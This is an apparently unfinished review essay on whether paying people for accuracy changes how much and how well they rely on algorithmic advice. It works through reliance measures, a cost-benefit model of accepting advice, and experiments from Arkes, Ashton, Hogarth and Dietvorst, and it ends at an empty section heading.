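# Paying people for accurate decisions made with algorithmic help: effects on use and on calibrated reliance

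## What is paid for, what is measured, and why following advice differs from using it well

People make many decisions with an algorithmic aid (a formula, a statistical model or an AI system) that suggests an answer but leaves the final decision to them. Someone booking a hotel may wonder whether a real guest wrote a glowing review, and a program may flag it as fake. The reader can accept the program's answer or reread the review and decide alone, but either choice can lead to a mistake because both programs and readers are fallible. Doctors using diagnostic software and lenders using credit scores face a similar choice, with more at stake.

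Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study these decisions in experiments. Some pay every participant the same fee. Others pay more for better answers, partly to imitate the consequences of real decisions and partly because they expect money to make people think harder. Researchers can learn whether pay for accuracy changes how much people use the aid without learning much about whether it makes them use the aid well, which means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

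### Ways of paying

Under flat pay, participants receive a fixed sum regardless of the quality of their answers. Performance pay ties at least some of the money to accuracy, which experimenters can do in several ways.

The simplest payment scheme is a fixed amount per correct answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and deceptive ones, and paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base of 5.83 euros. There were 16 reviews, so someone who guessed throughout could expect 96 cents in bonuses, and someone who got them all right would earn 1.92 euros, only 96 cents more.

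A threshold bonus goes only to people who pass a mark, say 80 percent correct. Someone well above or far below the mark gains little by working on the next question. A tournament pays by rank, so the value of a correct answer depends on how everybody else does. If all the competitors copy the same aid, none of them gets ahead, so a tournament can reward people for departing from the aid even when its advice is good.

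Experimenters can also present the bonus as money the participant stands to lose. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, used hotel reviews too. In one set of reviews participants started from a potential bonus of 2 dollars and lost 80 cents for every wrong answer, and in another they started from 1 dollar and lost 10 cents. On paper this is per-answer pay seen from the other side. The framing relies on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The small print matters as well: at 80 cents a mistake, the third mistake uses up the whole 2 dollars, and any later answer in that set carries no money at all. (Participants got no feedback, so they could not have known when they had reached that point.)

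### Answer, advice, answer again

Many experiments on advice use the judge-advisor procedure, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the first answer. The method comes from research on advice between humans. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of human reliance on AI and found that 20 used a stepwise procedure of this kind.

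Participants answer once before seeing the advice because, if their only answer matches the aid's, researchers can't tell whether the aid persuaded them or merely agreed with them. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists a compulsory first answer among the methods that can reduce overreliance, so the measuring procedure is itself a mild treatment. The procedure also gives everyone the advice, so it cannot show whether people would have chosen to consult the aid.

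For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who estimates the flight distance between two cities at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 of a possible 100 km toward the advice, so the weight they gave it is 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. People occasionally overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly cap those values at 1.

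People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found average shifts of 32, 37 and 48 percent towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. They also coded whether each study had offered an incentive for accuracy, but of all the factors they coded, only the adviser's description independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Because the studies differed in many other ways, this is weak evidence that pay makes no difference, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect.

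An average weight can hide different ways of using advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who moves 30 percent of the way towards the advice every time, or from one who ignores it on 70 percent of the questions and adopts it fully on the rest. In their own task, estimating the proportions of two colours on a screen, averaging was the most common strategy. A more basic limit here is that the formula leaves out the correct answer. Moving from 400 to 450 km after advice of 500 km scores 0.5 whether or not the advice was accurate.

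### Following advice and using it well

When answers are categories, such as fake or genuine, researchers count how often people's answers match the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. A third measure, the override rate, is the share of final decisions that differ from the system's, or one minus the agreement fraction. Raees and Papangelis object that agreement and switching don't take into account whether the advice should have been followed, and this is also true of the override rate.

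The remedy is to count correct and wrong advice separately. From here on, discrimination means the rate of following correct advice minus the rate of following wrong advice. Suppose people on flat pay follow correct advice 70 percent of the time and wrong advice 50 percent of the time, so their discrimination is 20 points. Performance pay then raises the rate for correct advice to 80 percent. If the rate for wrong advice also rises, to 60 percent, discrimination is still 20 points and only compliance has increased. If it falls to 30 percent, discrimination is 50 points and people are better at telling correct advice from wrong.

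The final score does not reliably distinguish these two outcomes, because it depends on how good the aid is. The table shows this for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination | Correct of 100, aid right on 80 | Correct of 100, aid right on 50 | Correct of 100, aid right on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
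| Flat pay | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 66 | 60 | 54 |
| More compliance | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 78 | 75 | 72 |

Blind compliance raises accuracy by six points when the aid is good and lowers it by six points when the aid is bad. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy could therefore report that pay helps, hurts or has no effect, even though it changed people's behavior in exactly the same way each time.

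*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) as without (40.0 percent), and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

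Discrimination also has a flaw, which is that it mixes skill at the task with skill at using the aid. Someone who never looks at the aid could still get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right, both when the aid is right and when it is wrong. Their answers would match right advice 80 percent of the time and wrong advice 20 percent of the time, giving them 60 points of discrimination even though they used no advice.

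Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by using the person's first answer. They exclude cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, and define two ratios for the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the right answer when they began wrong and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their answer when they began right and the aid was wrong. A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance.

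The two ratios have to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, the group that saw plain AI advice had a RAIR of about 30 percent and an RSR of about 72 percent. The researchers take the RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. That seems generous, because participants switched at nearly the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up a wrong answer for correct advice about 30 percent of the time, and a correct answer for wrong advice about 28 percent of the time. People who are stubborn and can't tell good advice from bad behave the same way. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's prediction. Its RAIR was 39 percent and its RSR 69 percent, so the gap between the two switching rates widened from between one and two points to about eight. This looks like a real but modest improvement in telling good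 advice from bad, though the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance.

Both ratios are persistently noisy because they rest on few decisions per person. Each participant saw eight reviews on which the AI was right and eight on which it was wrong, and people got a little over half of the reviews right unaided. Each person therefore had about four chances to correct a wrong answer by switching to the AI's, and about four to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

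In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the more fundamental criticism that all these measures judge a decision by how it happened to turn out. If an aid is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case and the person six times in ten, following the aid is the sensible choice every time, yet it is counted as overreliance when the aid turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the advice, and always chooses the option with the better expected result. They split the participants' shortfall in two. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the aid exactly as often as the participants did. Discrimination loss is the remainder, which comes from following the aid on the wrong cases.

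Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and others with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Bansal's team had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that they did, but this explained little of their shortfall, most of which was discrimination loss. The main analysis uses a demanding ideal, based in effect on the known outcome of each case in the data, but Guo and colleagues report the same conclusion with a more cautious version. In that experiment, a payment scheme that simply made people follow the AI less would have barely improved their performance.

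### When accepting the aid is worth it

People may also follow an aid that they believe to be worse than their own judgment, because thinking is work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this into a rule, building on a model from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In the model a person sees the aid's recommendation and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving also costs effort, λ, whether or not the answer is right. Write P_AI for the chance that the aid is right, and P_H for the chance that the person is right after solving. The average payoffs are then:

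accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Multiplying out turns the first line into P_AI × (γ + β) − β and the second into P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The −β drops out of the comparison, and dividing by γ + β leaves the condition for accepting:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Without the last term, which represents effort, a person would sensibly accept the aid only when it is at least as accurate as they are. The effort term lowers that threshold. Suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time, earns 6 cents for a correct answer with no penalty for a wrong one, and would give up 1 cent to avoid the effort of solving the question. The threshold is then 0.80 − 1/6, or about 0.63. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time is above this threshold. Accepting its answer earns 4.2 cents on average, while solving earns 4.8 cents minus 1 for effort, or 3.8, so the person does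 better by relying on the less accurate aid. If the reward rises to 50 cents, the threshold becomes 0.80 − 1/50, or 0.78. Accepting the same aid's answer now earns 35 cents on average and solving earns 39 after subtracting effort, so the person solves the question.

Holstein and colleagues conclude that people can over-rely on AI without being confused or lazy in the ordinary sense, and they propose an extra bonus for answering without it. Overreliance here means choosing the option less likely to be right, which is closer to Guo and colleagues' approach than to counting how often people follow wrong advice.

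The rule predicts that higher rewards should reduce use of the aid, but only for aids between the two thresholds, here 0.63 and 0.78. People should accept an aid that is better than they are, whatever the reward. Because the rule depends only on the sum of γ and β, a 10-cent reward for a right answer and a 10-cent fine for a wrong one should have identical effects. If framing a bonus as a loss changes behaviour, people must feel the loss as larger than it is. With flat pay, γ and β are both zero, so a person with no other reason to be right would accept every recommendation, however poor. Anyone on flat pay who rejects some recommendations must therefore value being right for reasons other than money.

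The derivation assumes that the person knows both their own accuracy and the aid's, and weighs them correctly. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is equally accurate on every case. An experimenter can display the aid's confidence, as Holstein and colleagues did, but people have to guess their own accuracy, and a wrong guess can reverse the effect of pay. Suppose someone believes they are right 80 percent of the time but is actually right 60 percent of the time, and the aid is right 75 percent of the time. For 6 cents they accept the aid's advice and are right 75 percent of the time, but for 50 cents they decide the question deserves their full attention, reject the advice, and are right 60 percent of the time.

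The rule also fits the judge-advisor procedure rather badly, because participants give their own answer before they see the advice. By then they have already made most of the effort λ represents, and only the smaller effort of reconsidering remains. Payment could therefore have a large effect when people can skip the thinking, but almost none when the experimenter makes them do it first.

### What money buys

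All of this assumes that the extra effort people are paid for produces better answers. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied performance pay, most of them with no algorithmic aid. The most common result was no effect on average performance, though pay increased effort more reliably. In one memory experiment, people's pupils widened more at higher stakes, which suggests they were working harder, but they were no more accurate, having already got 88 percent right at low stakes. In another, some participants earned 10 cents for each accountancy question plus a prize for the top five. They worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 items against 9.8, but when they only had to recognise items on a list, the gain was slight, at 16.3 against 15.8. Pay improved performance on tasks where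 more effort helps, and going from no performance pay to a little made a difference more often than going from a little to a lot. Camerer and Hogarth gathered their studies partly from what came to their attention and counted results without pooling them, so they could have recorded small effects as null. Paid participants did worse in a handful of judgment or decision tasks, some of which involved predictions that a simple formula already made fairly well.

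## Early experiments in which paid participants ignored a useful rule

In two of the experiments in which pay lowered accuracy, people had a decision rule to help them and were free to ignore it. The better known is *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), and the other is a 1990 study of bond ratings. Both were small and neither involved a computer program that gave advice, but they gave rise to the worry that paying people for accuracy makes them ignore good help.

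### Predicting honours from grades

Participants in the 1986 experiment saw the grades of 20 students and predicted whether each had won honours. Some also received a simple formula that predicted honours from the grades and was right 70 percent of the time. The experimenters told them its accuracy and warned them that it was hard to beat. Some participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, some earned 10 cents for each correct prediction, and some competed for a prize, worth about 7 dollars in 1997 money, that went to the best of 16 people.

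Camerer and Hogarth report that people without an incentive generally used the formula and got 66 percent right, while paid people tended to abandon it and got 63 percent. Their summary table instead lists 70 percent for people without an incentive, then 64 and 66 percent, with "control group" after the last number. Paid people did worse in both versions, by somewhere between three and six points.

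Even a six-point difference in accuracy is small over predictions about 20 students. Three points is 0.6 of a prediction, so participants paid per correct answer earned about 6 cents less than they would have with the unpaid group's accuracy, and about 14 cents less than if they had always followed the formula.

The accuracy figures also allow a rough guess at how often people departed from the formula. There are only two possible answers, so a departure is right exactly when the formula is wrong. Someone who departs on a randomly chosen share d of the students will be right on this share of them:

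0.70 × (1 − d) + 0.30 × d = 0.70 − 0.40 × d

An accuracy of 66 percent then means departing from the formula on 10 percent of the students, or two out of 20, and 63 percent means departing on 17.5 percent, or three and a half out of 20. Participants with some skill at choosing when to depart must have done so more often to score that low. Still, those who "abandoned" the formula may have agreed with it about most of the students.

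### Rating bonds with and without an aid

In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, Ashton (1990) asked participants to place companies' bonds in one of four rating categories, which grade how safe it is to lend to a company. Participants used three numerical measures of each company's financial performance, and some also had a decision aid, a score designed to predict the rating. Ashton offered people with and without the aid the same incentive, a prize of about 121 dollars (in 1997 money) for each of the best two of 51 people.

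These are the average numbers of correct ratings, as Camerer and Hogarth report them:

| | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 4.64 | 6.38 | 1.74 |
| Prize for the best two | 5.58 | 6.04 | 0.46 |
| Effect of the prize | +0.94 | −0.34 | |

The prize helped people who had only the financial measures but hurt people who also had the aid. Ashton also tested two other kinds of pressure. Without the aid, people who received feedback averaged 5.55 correct ratings and people who had to justify their answers in writing averaged 5.31, compared with 4.64 for people under no pressure.

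Ashton's subtitle calls the effects of incentives, feedback and justification "paradoxical". In the case of incentives, the prize wiped out about three quarters of the aid's value. This is surprising because, if the prize made people more careful and care improved their ratings, it should have helped people with the aid too, or at least not hurt them, since they could always have copied the aid. The paid group with the aid did still beat the paid group without it, so people hadn't ignored the aid entirely.

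Camerer and Hogarth also give the variance of the scores among people who had the aid, which was 1.85 without the prize and 3.35 with it. If these figures describe the spread between people, and if each group had as many as 51 members, then the drop of 0.34 is only about one standard error, and chance alone often produces a difference that size. The gain of 0.94 without the aid is nearly three standard errors. Both results would be weaker with smaller groups. It's therefore fairly safe to conclude that the prize did less good when people had the aid, but the evidence that it harmed them is much weaker. The rise in variance would fit a group in which some people stuck to the aid and others relied on their own judgment.

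### A prize rewards people for being different

Ashton's incentive was a tournament, as was one of the incentives in the honours experiment, and departing from a good rule can be a sensible strategy in a tournament.

Suppose 16 people compete for one prize on the 20 students, the formula gets exactly 14 right, and the experimenter breaks ties by lot. If everyone follows the formula, each person has a 1 in 16 chance of winning, or about 6 percent. If one person departs from it on a single student, picked at random, the formula has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about that student, and the person then scores 15 and wins outright. Departing from the formula lowers this person's expected score from 14 to 13.6 but raises their chance of winning nearly fivefold.

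Participants may not have reasoned like this, and the results can be explained without assuming that they did. But because they could have, a fall in accuracy under a tournament doesn't by itself show that they made a mistake. The people who earned 10 cents per correct prediction provide better evidence of mistakes, since they had no competitors and departing from the formula at random could only reduce their expected earnings.

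### Did they work too hard?

The usual explanation is that payment made people try harder, and that they spent the extra effort trying to beat the rule. Camerer and Hogarth suggest this explanation for the honours experiment, but note that Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly. They connect it with Dawes, Faust and Meehl's review of nearly a hundred field studies, in areas such as medicine and graduate admissions, where simple formulas often predicted better than experts. In such areas, a person who works harder has more chances to add something to the formula that makes its predictions worse.

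This is plausible, but another experiment in the same review had the opposite result. In a classic laboratory task, people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 70 percent of the time, the best policy is to bet on red every time, but people usually bet on each light roughly as often as it appears. When Siegel, Siegel and Andrews ran such a task in 1964, people chose the more frequent light 70 percent of the time without pay, 77 percent with a modest incentive and 93 percent with the strongest one. Everyone can see the rule "always bet on red" fail, much like the honours formula, yet money made people follow it more closely. A later experiment with price estimates also contradicted Arkes and colleagues' finding.

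Perhaps the difference is that one flash of a light looks like any other, while a student's grades can suggest reasons to depart from the rule. Someone who sees a poor mark in one course and excellent marks elsewhere can easily believe that this student is an exception, and someone with money at stake has more reason to look for exceptions. Betting on the rarer light may be mostly a way to relieve boredom, as Camerer and Hogarth suggest, and people will give that up for money.

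Extra effort also reduces errors more for some people than for others. In another accounting experiment from 1990, covered by Camerer and Hogarth, Awasthi and Pratt paid participants about $2.40 for each judgment problem they answered correctly. With pay, participants spent 5.7 minutes on the problems instead of 4.2, but the share making errors fell only from 46 to 41 percent. Among those who scored high on a test of "perceptual differentiation", it fell from 44 to 21 percent. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) describe the results of accounting experiments on incentives, including Ashton's, as mixed, and differences in ability are one likely reason.

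### Why overconfidence matters more than effort

Effort alone doesn't explain why paid people would do worse with a rule. The accept-or-solve rule compares the aid's accuracy with a person's own accuracy minus a penalty for effort that shrinks as the stakes rise. Under this rule, people who know their own accuracy refuse the aid only if they are more accurate than it is. Higher pay might lead them to answer more questions themselves, but their accuracy would go up.

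But higher pay can make someone who overrates their own ability less accurate. The imaginary person from earlier is right 60 percent of the time but believes it is 80 percent, and has a rule that is right 75 percent of the time. If working out an answer feels like a cost of 1 cent and a correct answer earns 10 cents, effort divided by stakes is 0.10 and the threshold for accepting a rule is 0.70, so they accept this one. If a correct answer earns a dollar, effort divided by stakes is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 0.79, so they refuse the rule and their accuracy falls from 75 to 60 percent.

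At the higher rate, the person expects to earn 79 cents per question, net of effort. They actually earn 59 cents, and would have earned 75 cents by copying the rule.

A person who knew their accuracy was 60 percent would accept the rule at either pay rate, and a person who believed it was 90 percent would refuse it at either rate. The higher rate only affects people who estimate their own accuracy at between about 76 and 85 percent. If one person in five were in that range, the accuracy of the whole group would fall by three points. A small average loss like the one in the honours experiment could therefore come from a minority who made a large mistake, while everyone else behaved as before.

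This account holds only if people are overconfident even after a warning that the formula is hard to beat. Coupey and Narayanan, in *Effects of Knowledge Types on Objective and Perceived Choice Performance*, offer some indirect support. They found that people tended to overrate their choices more when they knew about the particular options than when they knew a rule for choosing. A student's grades are knowledge about a particular case and may give people a feeling of insight that a formula doesn't. This is only an analogy, because Coupey and Narayanan were not studying pay.

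### Pay and learning from feedback

Feedback may not cure overconfidence, because people see failures whether they depart from a good rule or follow it. A rule with 70 percent accuracy is wrong about roughly six students out of 20. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, discuss the honours experiment as one in which people had feedback after their decisions. They also ran five experiments of their own to examine when money helps people learn from feedback.

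None of the five included an aid. Participants saw a number, W, and answered with another number between 1 and 1000. The correct answer, D, depended on W in a simple way (roughly 20 times W minus 1,020, plus a small random error), but nobody told them that. After each answer they saw the values of two other variables, which held limited clues to how the task worked, and a score:

score = 500 − α × (answer − D)²

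The constant α sets how steeply errors lower the score, a property Hogarth and colleagues call exactingness. An answer that is off by 50 scores 475 when α is 0.01 and minus 750 when α is 0.50. Paid participants earned one cent per point of their average score over 30 answers, and nothing if that average was negative.

In the first experiment, with 121 people, Hogarth and colleagues measured performance as 500 minus the average size of the error, to allow comparison across different scoring. With lenient scoring, paid people did much better than unpaid people (359 against 289). With intermediate scoring they did about the same (351 against 356), and with harsh scoring they did slightly worse (301 against 319). The difference under harsh scoring was not statistically significant on its own, but the overall pattern, in which the effect of pay depended on the harshness of the scoring, was.

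Hogarth and colleagues' explanation is that people keep and refine an approach that seems to be working and drop one that seems to be failing, and that money strengthens both tendencies. They also measured how erratically people responded to W. In the second round of the lenient version, paid people were about half as erratic as unpaid people (74 against 140 on their measure). In the harsh version, paid people were a little more erratic (150 against 137). The researchers found no sign in the timing or the course of learning that paid people gave up under harsh scoring, even though only about one person in twenty had a positive average by the second round.

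The times participants took fit poorly with the idea that pay works by making people put in more effort, though time is a crude measure of effort. In the first experiment, paid and unpaid participants took about equally long, even though pay changed how well they did. In the third experiment, everyone in the paid group earned something, and better scores earned more. Paid participants spent longer on the first round than unpaid ones, 28.7 minutes against 21.1, but did no better.

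Hogarth and colleagues' explanation could also explain the result with the honours formula. A paid participant who sees the formula fail takes this as a sign that it isn't good enough and starts to look for something better, while an unpaid participant isn't bothered by the failure. However, the formula was right 14 times out of 20, and according to Hogarth and colleagues, pay should make people stick more firmly to an approach that mostly succeeds. Their explanation therefore fits the honours experiment only if people compared the formula with perfection, or with how well they thought they could do themselves. In the second case, it depends on the same overconfidence as the calculation above.

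Better feedback helped more than money did. In the fifth experiment, participants saw the correct answer as well as their score. Average performance in the second round rose to 471, harsh scoring no longer lowered performance, and pay made no significant difference. However, Hogarth and colleagues excluded 11 of the 90 participants as outliers, ten of them from the harsh version, and most of those had rushed through without improving much. In the fourth experiment, some participants were told to use the first two rounds to work out how the task functioned, without worrying about their score. When everyone was paid in a third round, this group scored 397, compared with 359 for people who had been trying to score well without pay and 385 for people who had been paid throughout. This group also took about 50% longer over the whole task.

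### Following a rule that gives no warning

In the honours experiment, following the formula every time was close to the best anyone could do. The formula already used the grades that participants saw, so they had little extra information to help them spot its errors. They also got a single accuracy figure for all 20 students, with no indication of which predictions were more reliable. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether people will use a rule, but a poor test of how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

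The accuracy figures don't show whether pay changed discrimination either. Suppose the unpaid group followed the formula on 90 percent of the students, whether it was right or wrong. They would score 66 percent with no discrimination. If the paid group followed it 75 percent of the time when it was right and 65 percent of the time when it was wrong, they would have ten points of discrimination but score only 63 percent (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.35). They would depart from the formula on 28 percent of the students, and it would be wrong on only three eighths of those. Paid participants could therefore have become better at noticing the formula's mistakes and still done worse. A departure improves a person's expected score only where the formula is more likely to be wrong than right, and such cases may be rare when the formula is right 70 percent of the time.

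## Paid forecasters who could hand the forecast to an algorithm

The people who predicted honours could depart from the formula for one student and follow it for the next. In later experiments, people had to decide whether to use an aid at all (engagement) by choosing whether their own forecasts or an algorithm's would earn them money.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. People show algorithm aversion when they prefer human judgment to an algorithm that they know, or have seen, is more accurate.

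### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read a student's test scores, work experience and other details, and forecast the student's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model used the same details to make its own forecasts.

Three of the four groups began with 15 unpaid practice rounds. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, another made forecasts and saw the true results, and the third did both. Everyone then learned that they would make ten paid forecasts, each worth 1 dollar if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

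Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,036 people, who forecast how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. This time there was a single paid forecast, worth 1 dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Two tutorials that rerun the published data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the numbers who bet on the model:

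| What people saw in practice | Business students | Air passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

People were much less willing to bet on the model after seeing it perform, but seeing their own mistakes made no clear difference. The drop was smaller in the air passenger task, where the model's average error was about half as large as people's (4.3 ranks against 8.3). That may explain the smaller drop, but the participants and the pay also differed.

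### What refusing the model cost

In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Refusing the model cost them an average of 40 cents, in a session that paid $10 for showing up.

The 40 cents were also hard to anticipate. The model and the participants each came within 5 percentiles less than 20% of the time. At those rates, someone who saw both in 15 practice rounds would have seen the model succeed between two and three times and themselves about twice. The model's advantage was clearer in the average error (23 percentiles against 27), but the experimenters didn't base payment on that.

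Still, people didn't refuse the model only because they thought it was worse. After the paid rounds, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often the model's forecasts and their own would come within 5 percentiles. On average, people who had seen both in practice estimated 37 percent for the model and 32 percent for themselves. By those estimates, the model would have earned them about 50 cents more, yet 77 percent of them had bet on themselves. A few people with a very high opinion of the model could have pulled its average up, but across all five of the paper's studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also bet on the human.

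Effort cannot explain the choice either, because participants had to make all ten forecasts even if they chose the model.

Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation, and it probably contributed. In another of the studies, 354 people chose between betting on the model and betting on a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. They chose the model more often than people in the first experiment had, which is consistent with people overrating themselves. But seeing the model perform also made them less likely to bet on it, and overconfidence in their own forecasts would not explain that.

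Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a later explanation from Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, that people risk a very bad human forecast for the chance of an exceptionally good one. The air-passenger data fit this explanation poorly, because participants in that study thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank almost perfectly right.

### Three ways to pay for accuracy

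One of the five studies varied how participants were paid. All 206 saw both the model's forecasts and their own in practice, and this time they knew beforehand how the paid rounds would work. One group would earn 1 dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, a second would earn 1 dollar for each within 20 percentiles, and a third would earn 10 dollars minus 1 dollar for every 4 percentiles of average error.

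People with the easy 20-percentile target bet on the model least often. The difference was clear compared with the average-error group (p = 0.003) and borderline compared with the 5-percentile group (p = 0.059). The easy target barely changed people's confidence in the model but raised their confidence in themselves from 2.67 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. The way pay rewards accuracy can therefore affect how often people choose the model, perhaps because a generous target makes them feel competent.

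Refusing the model also cost more under the average-error rule. People's average error was about six percentiles larger than the model's, a difference worth roughly $1.50, nearly four times the loss in the first experiment. This group did not choose the model significantly more often than the 5-percentile group did, but with fewer than 75 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

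### Forty rounds with a share price

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany forecast whether the price of an imaginary share would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. In every round they could make the forecast themselves or leave it to a "forecasting computer". A correct forecast earned them 50 cents either way.

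The students knew exactly how the price came about:

price = 32A + B − 18C + 44D + random influence

The students saw the values of A, B, C and D before each forecast. Together these four factors always moved the price by less than 10 euros, up or down. The random influence was zero 40 percent of the time and otherwise plus or minus 10, 20 or 30 euros. It reversed the direction of the price change whenever it opposed the four factors, which happened 30 percent of the time. The computer applied the formula without the random influence, so it was right the other 70 percent of the time. The experimenters told the students this success rate and checked that they had understood it.

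No round gave the students a good reason to overrule the computer, since its chance of being right was always 70 percent. Someone with a pocket calculator and a lot of patience could match it, and five students consistently did the arithmetic. Someone who guessed would be right about half the time. The expected earnings per round are therefore:

computer: 0.70 × 50 = 35 cents

guessing: 0.50 × 50 = 25 cents

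Each refusal cost a guesser 10 cents. Over 40 rounds, that is the difference between 14 euros and 10.

The students nevertheless refused the computer in 54 percent of all their decisions, or nearly 22 rounds each. If they always guessed in those rounds, they gave up about 2.17 euros each, 15 percent of what the computer would have earned them. The true loss was probably a little smaller, because the five who calculated lost nothing and others may have done better than guessing by taking a rough look at the four factors.

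The students refused the computer less often as they gained experience. They chose it 25 percent of the time in the first five rounds, 42 percent in the next five and 46 percent in the five after that. The share then levelled off at 51 percent, both over the last 20 rounds and in the last five. In the last five rounds, 79 students used the computer more than they had in the first five, 17 used it less and 47 used it equally often.

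After every round, the students saw how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the computer. Someone who guessed every time had about a 24 percent chance of doing at least as well as the computer over the first ten rounds, but only about a 4 percent chance over all 40. Misleading early results could therefore explain some of the early refusals, but they hardly explain why students still refused the computer about half the time at the end. Filiz and colleagues conclude that overconfidence explains part of the aversion and that something else must explain the rest.

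### Separating money from experience

Both sets of experiments paid for accuracy, but watching the algorithm made people less likely to use it in one and more likely to use it in the other. A likely reason is that participants began with different expectations. In the business-school task, people who had skipped the practice guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles 47 percent of the time. The true figure was about 18 percent, so those who watched the model saw it do worse than they would have expected. The Ostfalia students knew from the start that the computer would fail in three rounds out of ten, and they could see how many euros they lost by ignoring it.

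In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) paid people to play rock-paper-scissors with the help of an algorithm that predicted the opponent's next move. Players relied on it less if it made mistakes early and more if it began well. Players who had just rejected the advice also tended to reject it again whatever the result, while those who had accepted it responded to the result. A similar habit might explain why the Ostfalia students stopped improving halfway through, although they were choosing whether to delegate and did not see the computer's forecast first.

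The payment alone can't explain the change over the 40 rounds, because a correct forecast earned 50 cents throughout. Filiz and colleagues credit the feedback and the financial incentive together. That is possible, since people may pay more attention to feedback when they are paid for correct forecasts, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. To do that, they would have needed students on a flat fee, some with feedback and some without.

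None of the experiments described so far in this section had a flat-pay group, so they show that aversion to algorithms can persist under performance pay, but not whether pay makes it stronger or weaker. In the business-school task, for example, 23 percent of people paid for performance bet on the model after seeing both sets of forecasts. If 10 percent would have chosen it without performance pay, then pay more than doubled the model's use, but if 40 percent would have, pay cut its use by almost half.

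According to *Knowing About Knowing*, a review by Burton, Stein and Jensen groups the causes of algorithm aversion and its remedies under five headings, one of which is incentives. If people neglect algorithms partly because they gain nothing by using them, paying for accuracy should help. It may well help, but a lack of pay can't be the whole cause, because Dietvorst's participants and the Ostfalia students had money at stake and often refused the better forecaster anyway. One could fairly object that 40 cents, or 10 cents a round, is a weak incentive. A proper test would vary the pay, as Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues did in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, where people with financial incentives relied on an algorithm more than people paid a fixed sum.

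### Buying an algorithm's advice

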